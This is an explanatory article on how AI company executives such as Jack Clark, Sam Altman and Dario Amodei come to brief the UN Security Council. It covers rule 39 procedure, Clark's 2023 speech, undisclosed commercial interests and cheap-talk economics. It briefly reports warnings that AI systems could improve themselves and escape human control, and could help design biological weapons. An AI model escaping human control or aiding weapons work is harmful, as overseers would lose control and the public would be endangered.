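# AI company executives as briefers to the United Nations and other intergovernmental bodies

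## How a company executive comes to address the UN Security Council

Executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have addressed the United Nations Security Council since July 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, spoke at the Council's first formal meeting on AI. On 23 September 2026, three chief executives spoke at a single meeting: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), they spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. All of them came as briefers, people whom the Council invites to inform it at the start of a meeting and who have no vote and take no oath.

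OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI companies, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The label fits Hugging Face less well because it mainly runs a platform on which other people share models. The Council heard from all three even though they have a financial interest in the rules that governments write for AI. The procedure for inviting them does not require anyone to mention that interest.

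### The Council and its monthly chair

The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions and the use of force. Such decisions need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Procedural decisions, including decisions to invite someone to speak, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed.

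Each member holds the Council presidency for one calendar month, in English alphabetical order, so a member's turn comes about every fifteen months. The presidency plans the month's programme of work. According to *The UN Security Council Handbook*, a guide from Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council, the UN Secretariat first supplies a base programme of expiring mandates and scheduled reports. The presidency then adds events it considers important. Diplomats from the fifteen missions agree on a draft about two weeks before the month begins, and the ambassadors go over it at a breakfast on the first working day.

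AI has reached the Council largely through those additions. The UK made it a signature event of its July 2023 presidency. South Korea did the same in September 2025, under the broad agenda item on maintaining peace and security, and France called the September 2026 meeting during its own presidency. The Council has no agenda item devoted to AI, and *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found too little consensus among the permanent members to create one. Whether the Council discusses AI in a given year, and whom it hears, therefore depends a good deal on which state holds the presidency and what that state wants.

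### From theme to invitation

The UK government was already campaigning on AI before the Security Council met on the subject in July 2023. It had published a white paper on regulating the technology in March, and on 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the day before the Council met, treated the meeting as part of that campaign.

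A Council presidency that wants a themed meeting usually circulates a concept note, a short paper that sets out the theme and the questions. The UK's ambassador sent hers to the Secretary-General on a Friday, in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). The UN issued it as a Council document on the Monday, and the Council met on the Tuesday. The public therefore had one day to read the note before the meeting, though members had probably seen drafts earlier.

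The note, about three pages long, opens with the economic promise of AI, including a Bloomberg estimate of a $1.3 trillion market for generative AI by 2032. It then covers uses in UN work, such as monitoring ceasefires, clearing mines and forecasting displacement, followed by risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation and help with designing weapons of mass destruction. Next it lists three guiding questions: how members can promote safe and responsible development, how AI can improve the UN's own peace and security work, and how the Council can better monitor the danger that AI will worsen conflicts. None of the questions is about what duties states should place on the firms that build the models. The omission is defensible because the Council is not an industry regulator, but it meant a company's representative could answer every question without discussing his employer's obligations.

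The last lines of the note list the chair, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly, and three briefers: the UN Secretary-General, Clark, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The note gives only a name and a post for Clark and Zeng. Woodward did not explain why Anthropic was chosen over its rivals or mention its commercial interests. The closest thing to a reason is a remark that the Council can offer a platform to "civil society experts", a term that doesn't usually cover company co-founders. The pairing of an American firm with a Chinese state academy looks like a deliberate attempt at balance, though this is a guess.

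A name in a concept note is only a proposal. The formal invitation comes under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which lets the Council invite Secretariat members or other persons "whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information or give other assistance. Rule 37 covers UN member states that are not on the Council. Rule 39 does not require the people invited to be independent. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Rules of Procedure*, an official guide to the rules, groups experts, non-governmental organisations and individuals under rule 39, with no separate category for people from companies.

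The Council as a whole decides whom to invite. Stefan Talmon, a professor of international law at Bonn, wrote in *Blocking and inviting civil society briefers to the UN Security Council* (2020) that presidencies invite briefers by established practice, not by right, and that any member may request an invitation for a briefer. Members usually agree on the names beforehand in informal consultations, and the Council then accepts them without a vote. In 2019 the Council issued 387 invitations under rule 39, of which 67 went to civil society. Germany accounted for 15 of those 67 in a single month as president, which suggests that a presidency with strong preferences can bring in many briefers.

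Refusals are rare. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws wrote the standard book on Council procedure, and in an update to it, Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*, counted three votes up to October 2020 in which the Council rejected a rule 39 invitation:

- In 1981 three Western members wanted to hear a Namibian political party. Opponents said that this would lend recognition to forces illegally occupying the territory, and only six members voted in favour.
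- In 2018 Russia proposed an official from a separatist region of eastern Ukraine and cast the only vote in favour.
- In October 2020 Russia, then president, proposed José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, for a meeting on Syria. Six Western members objected that he had left the post years before the watchdog took up Syria. He got three votes.

The arguments in these cases concerned a speaker's standing or knowledge, and nobody objected to a financial interest. The voting rules matter for company briefers too, because neither China nor the United States can veto the other's favoured executive, but any seven members can exclude an executive by withholding their votes. An excluded speaker's remarks may still be heard in the Council. After losing the vote, the Russian ambassador read Bustani's intended remarks aloud as part of Russia's national statement.

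Security Council members have become more willing to contest procedure. Sievers and Daws counted 32 procedural votes on all subjects since 2000, eight of them in 2024 (*Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, 2025). Before a debate on working methods that year, Security Council Report expected some permanent members to complain that the choice of civil society briefers had become politicised (*Working Methods Open Debate*, 2024).

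Most of the bargaining over names happens in private. On 22 September 2026, the day before the three chief executives spoke, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day, a French official listed only four speakers, the three executives and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). After the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, named the same four and did not explain DeepSeek's absence. Reuters' sources may have been wrong, or the company, its government or another Council member may have changed its mind.

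### What the Council's guidance asks of briefers

The Council collects its working methods in a document that diplomats call note 507, after its document number. It is guidance and does not have the force of a Council decision. The current version, the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), has one sentence on the choice of briefers, in which the members "note the value of hearing the perspectives of a variety of briefers" under rule 39. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Press Statement on Adoption of Revised Presidential Note 507* (2024) lists that sentence among the revisions made that December, well over a year after Clark's appearance.

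The rest of the note's section on briefings covers logistics and safety. Briefers should keep their opening remarks to 15 minutes and concentrate on key issues. They may appear by video, as Amodei and Delangue did. Members should guard them against reprisals, a danger for a human rights worker who criticises her own government. The section has no criteria for choosing between experts and no request that briefers disclose their employer, shareholdings or clients. Other parts of the UN do have disclosure rules for their advisers.

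Council members acknowledge that concept notes are useful for open debates and encourage presidencies to prepare them early, but they set no deadline and no required contents.

### Four kinds of meeting, and what each leaves behind

The format of a meeting decides who may speak, and also whether anyone outside the room can later check what a speaker said.

| Format | Who takes part | Record | Example on AI or new technology |
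| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Briefing | Invited briefers, then Council members | Verbatim transcript and UN Web TV video | UK meeting, July 2023 |
| Open debate | Council members, other UN states on request, often briefers | Verbatim transcript and UN Web TV video | South Korean meeting, September 2025 |
| Arria-formula meeting | Anyone the organising members invite; Council members may stay away | No written record; video of most open ones since August 2016; sometimes a summary | Meeting by China, Kenya and Mexico on emerging technologies, May 2021 |
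| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members and invited speakers, in private | None | Dialogue on practical uses of AI, 2 September 2026 |

An open debate is longer than a briefing and lets dozens of states add their views, so invited speakers have a smaller share of the meeting. At the South Korean open debate, the briefers were followed by a long list of governments. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the Secretary-General and two academics as the expected briefers.

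The Arria formula is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in March 1992 wanted his colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest's eyewitness account of the war in Bosnia. No existing format allowed the priest to brief them privately, so Arria invited the other members to meet him over coffee in the delegates' lounge. An Arria meeting still doesn't need the full Council's agreement, so it is the easiest way to bring in a speaker whom some members dislike.

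An informal interactive dialogue is more official, since the president chairs it and all members attend, but it is closed to the public. If an executive told the Council something important there, the public would have no transcript to compare with later events.

### Why "witness" is a loose word

A briefing can resemble testimony before a national legislature, with an expert at a table delivering a prepared statement on camera, but it lacks the features that let listeners test testimony. Altman has done both. On 16 May 2023 he testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

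Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, swore in all three witnesses before they spoke, whereas a Security Council president gives briefers the floor and thanks them without administering an oath.

Altman appeared before the Senate voluntarily, but a Senate committee can issue a subpoena, and a person who defies one risks prosecution for contempt of Congress and up to a year in jail. Rule 39 only allows the Security Council to invite people, so an executive who would rather not discuss recent problems can decline.

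A Senate hearing and a Council briefing probably differ most in the questioning. Senators questioned the three witnesses, with follow-ups, for most of a hearing that lasted nearly three hours. Senator John Kennedy raised Altman's financial interest directly by asking whether he made a lot of money, and Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and held no equity in OpenAI. In a Council briefing, members follow the briefers with their own statements, which are usually written in advance and which the guidance asks them to keep to five minutes. A president can return the floor to a briefer for a reply, but members have no allotted time to press a briefer for answers. Note 507 encourages briefers to answer questions directly, but that passage concerns the Council's closed consultations.

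After the hearing, senators sent Altman written questions, which he answered for the record. The subcommittee could also have demanded internal papers. The UN Security Council asks less of its briefers. The Secretariat circulates the text of a briefing, and the Council encourages speakers with complicated facts to supply a written summary. The Council can investigate, and has set up commissions of inquiry on Darfur and on chemical weapons in Syria, but a briefing does not trigger an investigation.

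Neither the UN Charter nor the Security Council's rules contains a penalty for a briefer who misleads the Council, though the speaker risks embarrassment because the transcript stays public. By contrast, a witness who lies under oath to the US Congress faces up to five years in prison for perjury, and a separate statute covers unsworn false statements to a congressional investigation.

The law is only a limited safeguard against false Senate testimony. Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare, and perjury law covers only statements that the speaker does not believe. Much of Altman's testimony in May 2023 was forecasts and policy advice, including a proposal for a licensing agency, and forecasts would be hard to prosecute. The difference between testifying to the Senate and briefing the Security Council matters most for factual claims, such as what a model did in a test, whether a company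 has a stronger unreleased model, or what went wrong last month.

### What the companies know and governments do not

Those are also the claims for which governments most need the companies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For those seven months, only OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and outside testers chosen by OpenAI knew what the most capable language model of its day could do. On release, OpenAI published test scores but withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

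Tests raise a similar problem. Outsiders can learn something from a published score, but the company decides which tests to run on an unreleased model, and its staff see the runs that went badly. Government institutes now test some models before release, mostly with access that developers grant by agreement. Incidents are even harder for outsiders to learn about. If a model misbehaves inside a company's own network, the company's staff are the first to know, and for years no law required them to tell anyone. The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law now require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and a California state agency, respectively. Neither law requires the reports to be sent to the Security Council.

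The Center on International Cooperation found that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI risks and has no systematic way to draw on the scientific bodies that the rest of the UN has been building. It recommends recurring briefings. Even less was available in July 2023, when the UN had no scientific panel on AI and the incident-reporting laws did not exist. The UK did not set up its AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, until that November. A Council presidency that wanted to know what the newest models could do had few people to ask outside the companies building them.

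## July 2023: an Anthropic co-founder briefs the Council

On 2 July 2023, two weeks before the Council's first formal meeting on AI, Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) listed three expected briefers: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind; and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By the time Woodward sent the UK's concept note on 14 July, Jack Clark and Yi Zeng had replaced Hassabis and Lee.

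The first pair also matched a Western AI company with someone based in China, so the balance was probably deliberate. But both speakers in that pair had a financial stake in the industry, so the UK doesn't seem to have been looking for disinterested speakers. Anthropic was an obvious replacement for Google DeepMind. On 12 June Prime Minister Sunak had announced that those two companies and OpenAI would give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research. So Anthropic was already working with the government that chaired the meeting, and nobody mentioned this to the Council.

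### What Britain wanted from the meeting

In an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), the UK's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, said that his country would use its presidency to defend the UN Charter over Ukraine and to promote cooperation on future technologies. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*, Woodward asked reporters on 3 July to imagine unregulated autonomous weapons or AI in control of nuclear weapons, neither of which Clark discussed.

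The UK also had its autumn summit on AI safety to promote. Foreign Secretary Cleverly told the Council that the UK was hosting the summit because many of the world's leading AI developers and safety researchers worked there. He added that "pioneering AI companies" would need to work with governments. The Council had nothing to decide, since the UK had not planned a resolution or statement.

### Clark's argument

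The meeting ran from 10.05 a.m. to 12.15 p.m. Guterres spoke first, followed by Clark and Zeng, who both joined by video. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark began with his conclusion that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". He said governments should build up their own capacity and make the development of powerful AI a shared effort across society.

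He supported this claim with recent examples. Around 2013 DeepMind had taught an AI system to play old computer games such as Pong. By 2023, he said, the same techniques could beat military pilots in simulated dogfights, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and help design computer chips. He expected progress to continue, with companies still directing it because they had the computers, data and capital.

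Clark saw two dangers in the systems themselves, misuse and unpredictability. A system that helps people understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. On unpredictability, he compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. He said that users find purposes for a system that its makers never thought of, and that a system can develop subtle faults after release that nobody saw in the laboratory. He added that it was fragile to have so few organisations developing the technology.

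Clark then asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that anyone can buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that keeps getting cheaper and better. He said that whoever sells this labour to the world gains political influence, and that companies are currently the sellers. He asked several questions about who should have that power and how governments should regulate it.

He proposed testing for the part of the problem he thought tractable. Societies examine people before trusting them with critical jobs in the emergency services or the military, he argued, so they should examine AI systems too. But there were no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced models for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without them, governments would struggle to write rules that hold developers to account, and companies would keep what he called an "information advantage"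 over governments. Sensible regulation therefore had to start with the ability to measure a system's capabilities and flaws. He warned that governments risked regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to govern it, if they did not invest in that ability.

Clark published the speech and his reasons for giving it on his own website, in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*. He wanted to convey two problems: the safety of the technology and the political power that its development was giving to private firms. He thought that many people in AI policy cared about the first and neglected the second. In his view, a world that fully solved safety but left power concentrated could become so unstable that the safety work "may not mean much". He acknowledged that some people would find this controversial.

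Clark wrote that his text differed from the delivered speech by about 20 words. In his text, testing is "the most useful thing we can work on", whereas in the UN's record it is "a useful thing". The Associated Press reporter also heard "most useful", so the UN's editors may have introduced the weaker wording.

Testing could reduce the companies' information advantage and catch some misuse and some faults, but it would do much less about the political power that Clark described in his analogy. Even if a government could measure exactly how dangerous a model is, it would not own the computers that trained the model or share in the influence that comes from selling it. Clark's opening call for a "shared endeavour" addresses that problem and is more radical than his fairly modest proposal for testing. But he never explained whether sharing would mean public ownership, publicly funded models,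 a vote for outsiders on what gets built, or something else.

### How Guterres and Zeng differed from him

| Briefer | Main worry | Main proposal | On companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guterres | Malicious use, disinformation, AI linked to nuclear and biological technology | A new UN entity to monitor and govern AI | Their leading role has few parallels in strategic technologies |
| Clark | Misuse, unpredictability, power held by a few firms | Government capacity to test AI systems | Governments must be able to hold them accountable |
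| Zeng | AI that makes decisions for people, above all in weapons and diplomacy | A Council working group on AI for peace and security | None |

Clark and Zeng described AI differently to the Council. Clark spoke of "artificial experts" that anyone with enough money and data could create. Zeng said that existing AI, including systems like ChatGPT, processed information without real understanding and was "not truly intelligent". He even objected to chatbots using the word "I". The two accounts could both be true, because a system might do an expert's work without understanding it in Zeng's sense, but neither man addressed the other's view and no member asked them to.

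Zeng, the academic, gave a more alarming briefing than Clark, the company executive, who did not mention extinction. Zeng told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had found no way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that humans had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that a solution might take decades.

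Zeng also had institutional ties, as he worked for a Chinese state academy and, according to the Associated Press, co-directed a China-UK centre on AI ethics. The second role may help explain why a British presidency picked him. He presented his remarks as a personal view.

The briefers also disagreed about institutions. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls for a UN entity inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He said the entity could pool expertise for governments, which had a "huge skills gap" on AI. He was also convening an advisory board to report on options by the end of the year. Minutes later, Clark said failed approaches to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas"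 that nobody could support with measurements. He had presumably written the line beforehand and not aimed it at Guterres, but a diplomat could easily have taken it as a reason to wait before creating a new agency.

### What the members did with it

The other fourteen members spoke after Cleverly's national statement, mostly from prepared texts. According to the record, nobody asked Clark a question. Switzerland was the only member to attribute a specific idea to him. Its ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, said he had made clear the need for a common framework among governments, businesses, civil society and researchers. Her summary was milder than his remarks because it left out his worry about corporate power. She also quoted Zeng as saying that AI should never pretend to be human.

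China came closest to Clark's proposal. Ambassador Zhang Jun wanted stronger evaluation of AI over its whole life cycle, so that people could "press the pause button" at critical moments, and accountability mechanisms at leading technology companies. Clark had just praised China's new rules on generative AI, so the two had some common ground, but Zhang's statement reads like settled Chinese policy and probably wasn't influenced by the briefing. The United States pointed to a voluntary risk framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and to President Biden's meeting with AI companies in May. Russia thought developers should regularly assess risks themselves. No member offered to build or pay for the public testing capacity Clark was asking for.

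Several states did talk about power, but mainly between countries. Zhang attacked developed countries that form "exclusive clubs" and obstruct other countries' technology. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, warned that computing power, data and skills were spread unevenly across the world. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy came nearest to Clark's concern when he complained that digital technology was concentrating wealth in a small group of elites and companies. He said that states should take the lead in regulating AI, but he rejected any supranational oversight body. He also accused American intelligence services of meddling in technology firms. The United Arab Emirates instead worried that rigid rules would hold back innovation in emerging countries.

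Council members disagreed over whether the Council should deal with AI at all, as Security Council Report had predicted. Brazil's ambassador, who read out a paragraph written by ChatGPT, thought it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Ghana wanted the wider UN membership to develop the principles. But Malta and Switzerland thought the Council had a duty to monitor AI.

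Polyanskiy gathered from the briefers that the technology was at an early stage, with far more unknowns than knowns, and inferred that the Security Council was not an obvious place to discuss it. Clark had argued that the same uncertainty was a reason for governments to invest in learning more. Admitting ignorance to the Council is therefore risky, because members can use it to argue for either action or delay.

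Zeng's proposal did no better than Clark's. No member supported his idea of a working group, although China suggested that the Council study the effects of AI in conflicts. The Council did not later create the group.

Coverage of the meeting made some of the speakers' statements stronger than they were. The Associated Press report, carried as ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), presented Clark's speech as an admission he never quite made. He said that companies should not develop AI alone and that they could earn the world's trust through good testing. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) led instead with the Chinese and American warnings. Even the UN's own press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, overstated one speaker's position.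 In the verbatim record, Gonçalves called for a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, but in the summary he appears to believe that such evidence already existed.

### What a listener could check

A mission with a technical adviser, at least, could check Clark's historical examples. DeepMind had published its work on computer games. An AI system had beaten an American fighter pilot in a simulated contest in 2020, and DeepMind and Swiss researchers had controlled plasma in an experimental fusion device in 2022. The chip example was less reliable. Google had published a method for laying out chips in 2021, but by the time of the speech other engineers were disputing how well it worked. Clark didn't mention the dispute, and his audience was unlikely to know of it.

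His claim about missing standards was roughly right. "No best practices" was fair for dangerous capabilities but a little strong for discrimination, because Stanford researchers had published a broad set of tests for language models in late 2022 that covered bias and included an Anthropic model. The claim also matched the company's established position. In a June comment to the US government, Anthropic (2023) wrote that no "robust and comprehensive process" existed for evaluating advanced AI systems.

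The biological weapons claim mattered most to a security body and was the hardest to check. Clark said only that a helpful system "may" also be usable for weapons. He gave no test result, named no model and put no date on the danger. A week later, on 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. He said that existing tools could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Clark may have had good reasons for holding back, such as the sensitivity of the details or an agreed date for making the work public. Still, the Council heard only a general possibility from a firm that had specific findings, which was an example of the information advantage Clark was describing.

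Nobody outside the companies could fully check his claims about unpredictability either, but other speakers gave them some support. Guterres said the technology's designers did not know where it might lead, and Albania's ambassador said scientists often could not explain their models' outputs. These speakers had no products to sell, although they may have been repeating what developers had told them.

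### Whose interests the speech served

The request for testing suited Anthropic, which presented itself as the safety-minded developer. According to the Associated Press, Clark said the company went to great lengths to train its chatbot to be cautious. Such a company should do better than its rivals if governments start grading models on safety.

Anthropic had also been making the same request in Washington for months. In April 2023, its *An AI Policy Tool for Today* asked for ambitious funding for NIST and described measurement as a prerequisite for effective regulation. According to AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards*, the company said the money would help create "a market for system certification". The proposal the Council heard in July was largely this domestic one, adapted for an international audience.

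The proposal was easy for a developer to accept. VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* compared it with other ideas circulating that spring, including an international agency, a full regulatory regime and a temporary pause in AI development. Clark told the site that the NIST request "doesn't require anything too wild". All three alternatives would have constrained Anthropic more than a better-funded standards agency would. And if regulation has to wait until measurement is good enough, firms can keep releasing models in the meantime. Clark's sequence was probably both convenient for his employer and correct on the merits. A government with no way to test a model would find it hard to enforce a rule about what the model can do.

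Other parts of the speech look more like statements against interest, claims that would hurt the speaker if people believed them. Clark told governments that firms like his knew more than they did, that this was a problem, and that an industry left unchecked might capture its regulators. A firm that cared only about being left alone would not have volunteered this. These remarks deserve some extra credit, but less than they first seem to. Any harm from them fell on the whole industry, and Clark named no duty that Anthropic should accept, such as a licence, legal liability or compulsory disclosure of test results. Sceptics quoted by the Associated Press also argued that regulation could favour rich early movers, because smaller rivals would struggle to afford compliance. They meant OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic had Google's backing.

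Even the frightening parts of the speech had a commercial side. The co-founder warned that AI was becoming cheap, capable labour, which was also roughly what Anthropic hoped to sell.

### What he disclosed

Clark told the Council that he came from the industry. He called Anthropic "my own company" and listed its chatbot, Claude, among the models that "corporate interests" were developing.

Clark did not tell the Council, which had not asked, that he stood to gain financially as a co-founder, that Google was an investor, or that Anthropic was lobbying for the kind of testing he recommended. By contrast, when TIME profiled him later that year in *Jack Clark*, it disclosed that Salesforce had invested in Anthropic and that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, owned TIME.

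In closing, the chair thanked Clark and Zeng as "our technical experts", which did not help members weigh what they had heard. Clark knew the technology well, but he had trained as a writer, not as an AI scientist. He had reported on technology before becoming policy director at OpenAI, and at Anthropic he was the policy chief, whose job was to deal with governments.

### What became of government testing

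The Council did not act on Clark's proposal, but governments took up the idea elsewhere. The United States announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, at almost the same time as the UK, and put it inside NIST, the agency Anthropic had wanted Congress to fund. The speech probably had little to do with either institute. The UK had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, three months before Clark spoke, and that taskforce became the UK institute.

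In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government on research and testing. Funding remained a problem, and in January 2025 *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still argued for funding federal work on AI. Both institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

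Clark grew more guarded about state power. In a June 2024 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison quoted him as urging extreme caution about giving governments new powers, because they rarely give any back. Clark still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems could do. This position is hard to reconcile with the 2023 call for governments to make AI development a shared endeavour, but it is consistent with the testing proposal, which would have governments measure AI systems but would not by itself let them stop anything.

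The company's position moved the other way. According to Peter Wildeford's forum summary of *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), Anthropic asked the US government in March 2025 to keep its institute and strengthen the government's own ability to evaluate models. It also wanted mandatory pre-release testing for models that reached ASL-3, a level on Anthropic's own scale for systems that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Two months later, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model as a precaution.

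In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed its provisions on safety testing and said that many of its recommendations matched the company's own. By June 2026, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic was proposing that the government be able to block models that fail their tests. That power could prevent Anthropic from launching a product, which nothing in Clark's 2023 briefing would have done.

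## What theory says about advice from an expert with a stake

Clark's 2023 briefing mixed claims that suited Anthropic with claims that could have hurt it, and his listeners could check only some of them. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied situations like this, in which one person knows more than the person who has to decide and wants the decision to go a certain way. They have mostly had salesmen and company managers in mind.

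A lot depends on whether the expert can prove what he says. Advice is called cheap talk when the expert loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot verify it. With verifiable disclosure, the expert can hold back evidence but cannot fake it. A Council briefing usually contains both kinds of advice. A diplomat can look up a published test score but cannot check a forecast about next year's models.

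### Why precise advice fails and vague advice can survive

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. An expert sees the state of the world and sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the simplest version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants an action equal to the state. The expert wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount b, his bias, and both of them know b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one he wanted.

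Suppose an expert who sells computers advises a government on what share of a budget to spend on them. The right share is 0.5 and his bias is 0.1, so he would like the government to spend 0.6. If the government believed him, he would say 0.6. If it expected this and subtracted 0.1, he would say 0.7, and it would then have to subtract 0.2. Each correction gives him a reason to exaggerate more, so the government soon learns nothing from an exact figure.

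Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the expert can say only "low" or "high", and the government responds to each word with the average of the states in which he would use it. He will be honest if he is indifferent between the two words at the cutoff between them. This happens when the action he wants at the cutoff, which is the cutoff plus b, is halfway between the government's two responses. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. "Low" then means 0 to 0.3 and the government picks 0.15, while "high" means 0.3 to 1 and it picks 0.65. An expert who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses. An expert who sees 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he gains nothing by saying "high".

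With more than two messages, the same reasoning makes each interval 4b wider than the one below it. For N messages, the extra widths relative to the lowest interval add up to 2bN(N−1). The intervals together span 0 to 1, and the lowest must have some width, so N messages are possible only if 2bN(N−1) < 1. For two messages, b must be below 1/4. At b = 0.1, a third message doesn't fit, because the sum is 1.2. At b = 0.02, five messages fit, with a sum of 0.8, but a sixth does not.

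| Bias b | Most messages possible | States each message covers | Listener's actions | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50, 0.82 | 0.0065 |

A listener who ignores every expert with a stake makes a mistake. When the expert's bias is b = 0.1, one word from the expert removes more than 60% of the listener's expected squared error.

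"Low" is the more useful word. The expected squared error is 0.0075 after "low" and 0.041 after "high", because advice that goes against the expert's bias is more precise than advice that goes along with it. A company that wants lighter rules than the public interest requires is biased downwards, so its advice is more precise when it calls for strict rules. With a downward bias of 0.1, "strict rules are needed" covers only the states from 0.7 to 1, while "light rules will do" covers everything from 0 to 0.7.

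The expert also loses from this vagueness. In this version of the model, his expected loss is the listener's expected squared error plus b squared. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) points out that both therefore prefer the more informative outcome. At b = 0.1, the expert loses about 0.041 with two messages, but would lose only 0.01 if he could commit to telling the truth. A company with a modest bias therefore has a selfish reason to want outsiders to check its claims.

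Even when the expert's bias is small, the listener may learn nothing. If the listener ignores every message, the expert has no reason to make his messages informative, so the listener has no reason to start paying attention, and this can persist. An expert who wants the same action regardless of the truth conveys nothing. If a company would oppose binding rules in every circumstance, its opposition is no evidence about whether the rules are needed.

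Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof but supplied a sound one, and the theorem is correct. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed in the laboratory that people pass on less information as their interests diverge from the recipient's. But the subjects were also consistently more truthful than the theory predicts. Chief executives with billions at stake may not behave like laboratory subjects.

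The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) showed that a longer exchange can improve the outcome for biases from 1/8 up to about 0.35. A Council briefing is close to a single message because members have no allotted time for follow-up questions.

### How to read silence

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) considers a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. A box holds from zero to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may be vague on the label but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. The best unlabelled box then holds 99, so its seller also gains by disclosing the number, and the same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on. Buyers take a label reading "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven.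 They conclude that a box with no label is empty. Economists call this process unravelling, and in theory it leads sellers to disclose everything even when no law requires it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom then supposed that the buyer can take in only a few of the pieces. In that case, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

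A 15-minute briefing closely resembles this second case. If an executive mentions three good results out of twenty safety tests, listeners should conclude only that none of the other seventeen was better than the weakest of the three, not that the seventeen were disasters. To infer this, they have to know that there were twenty tests.

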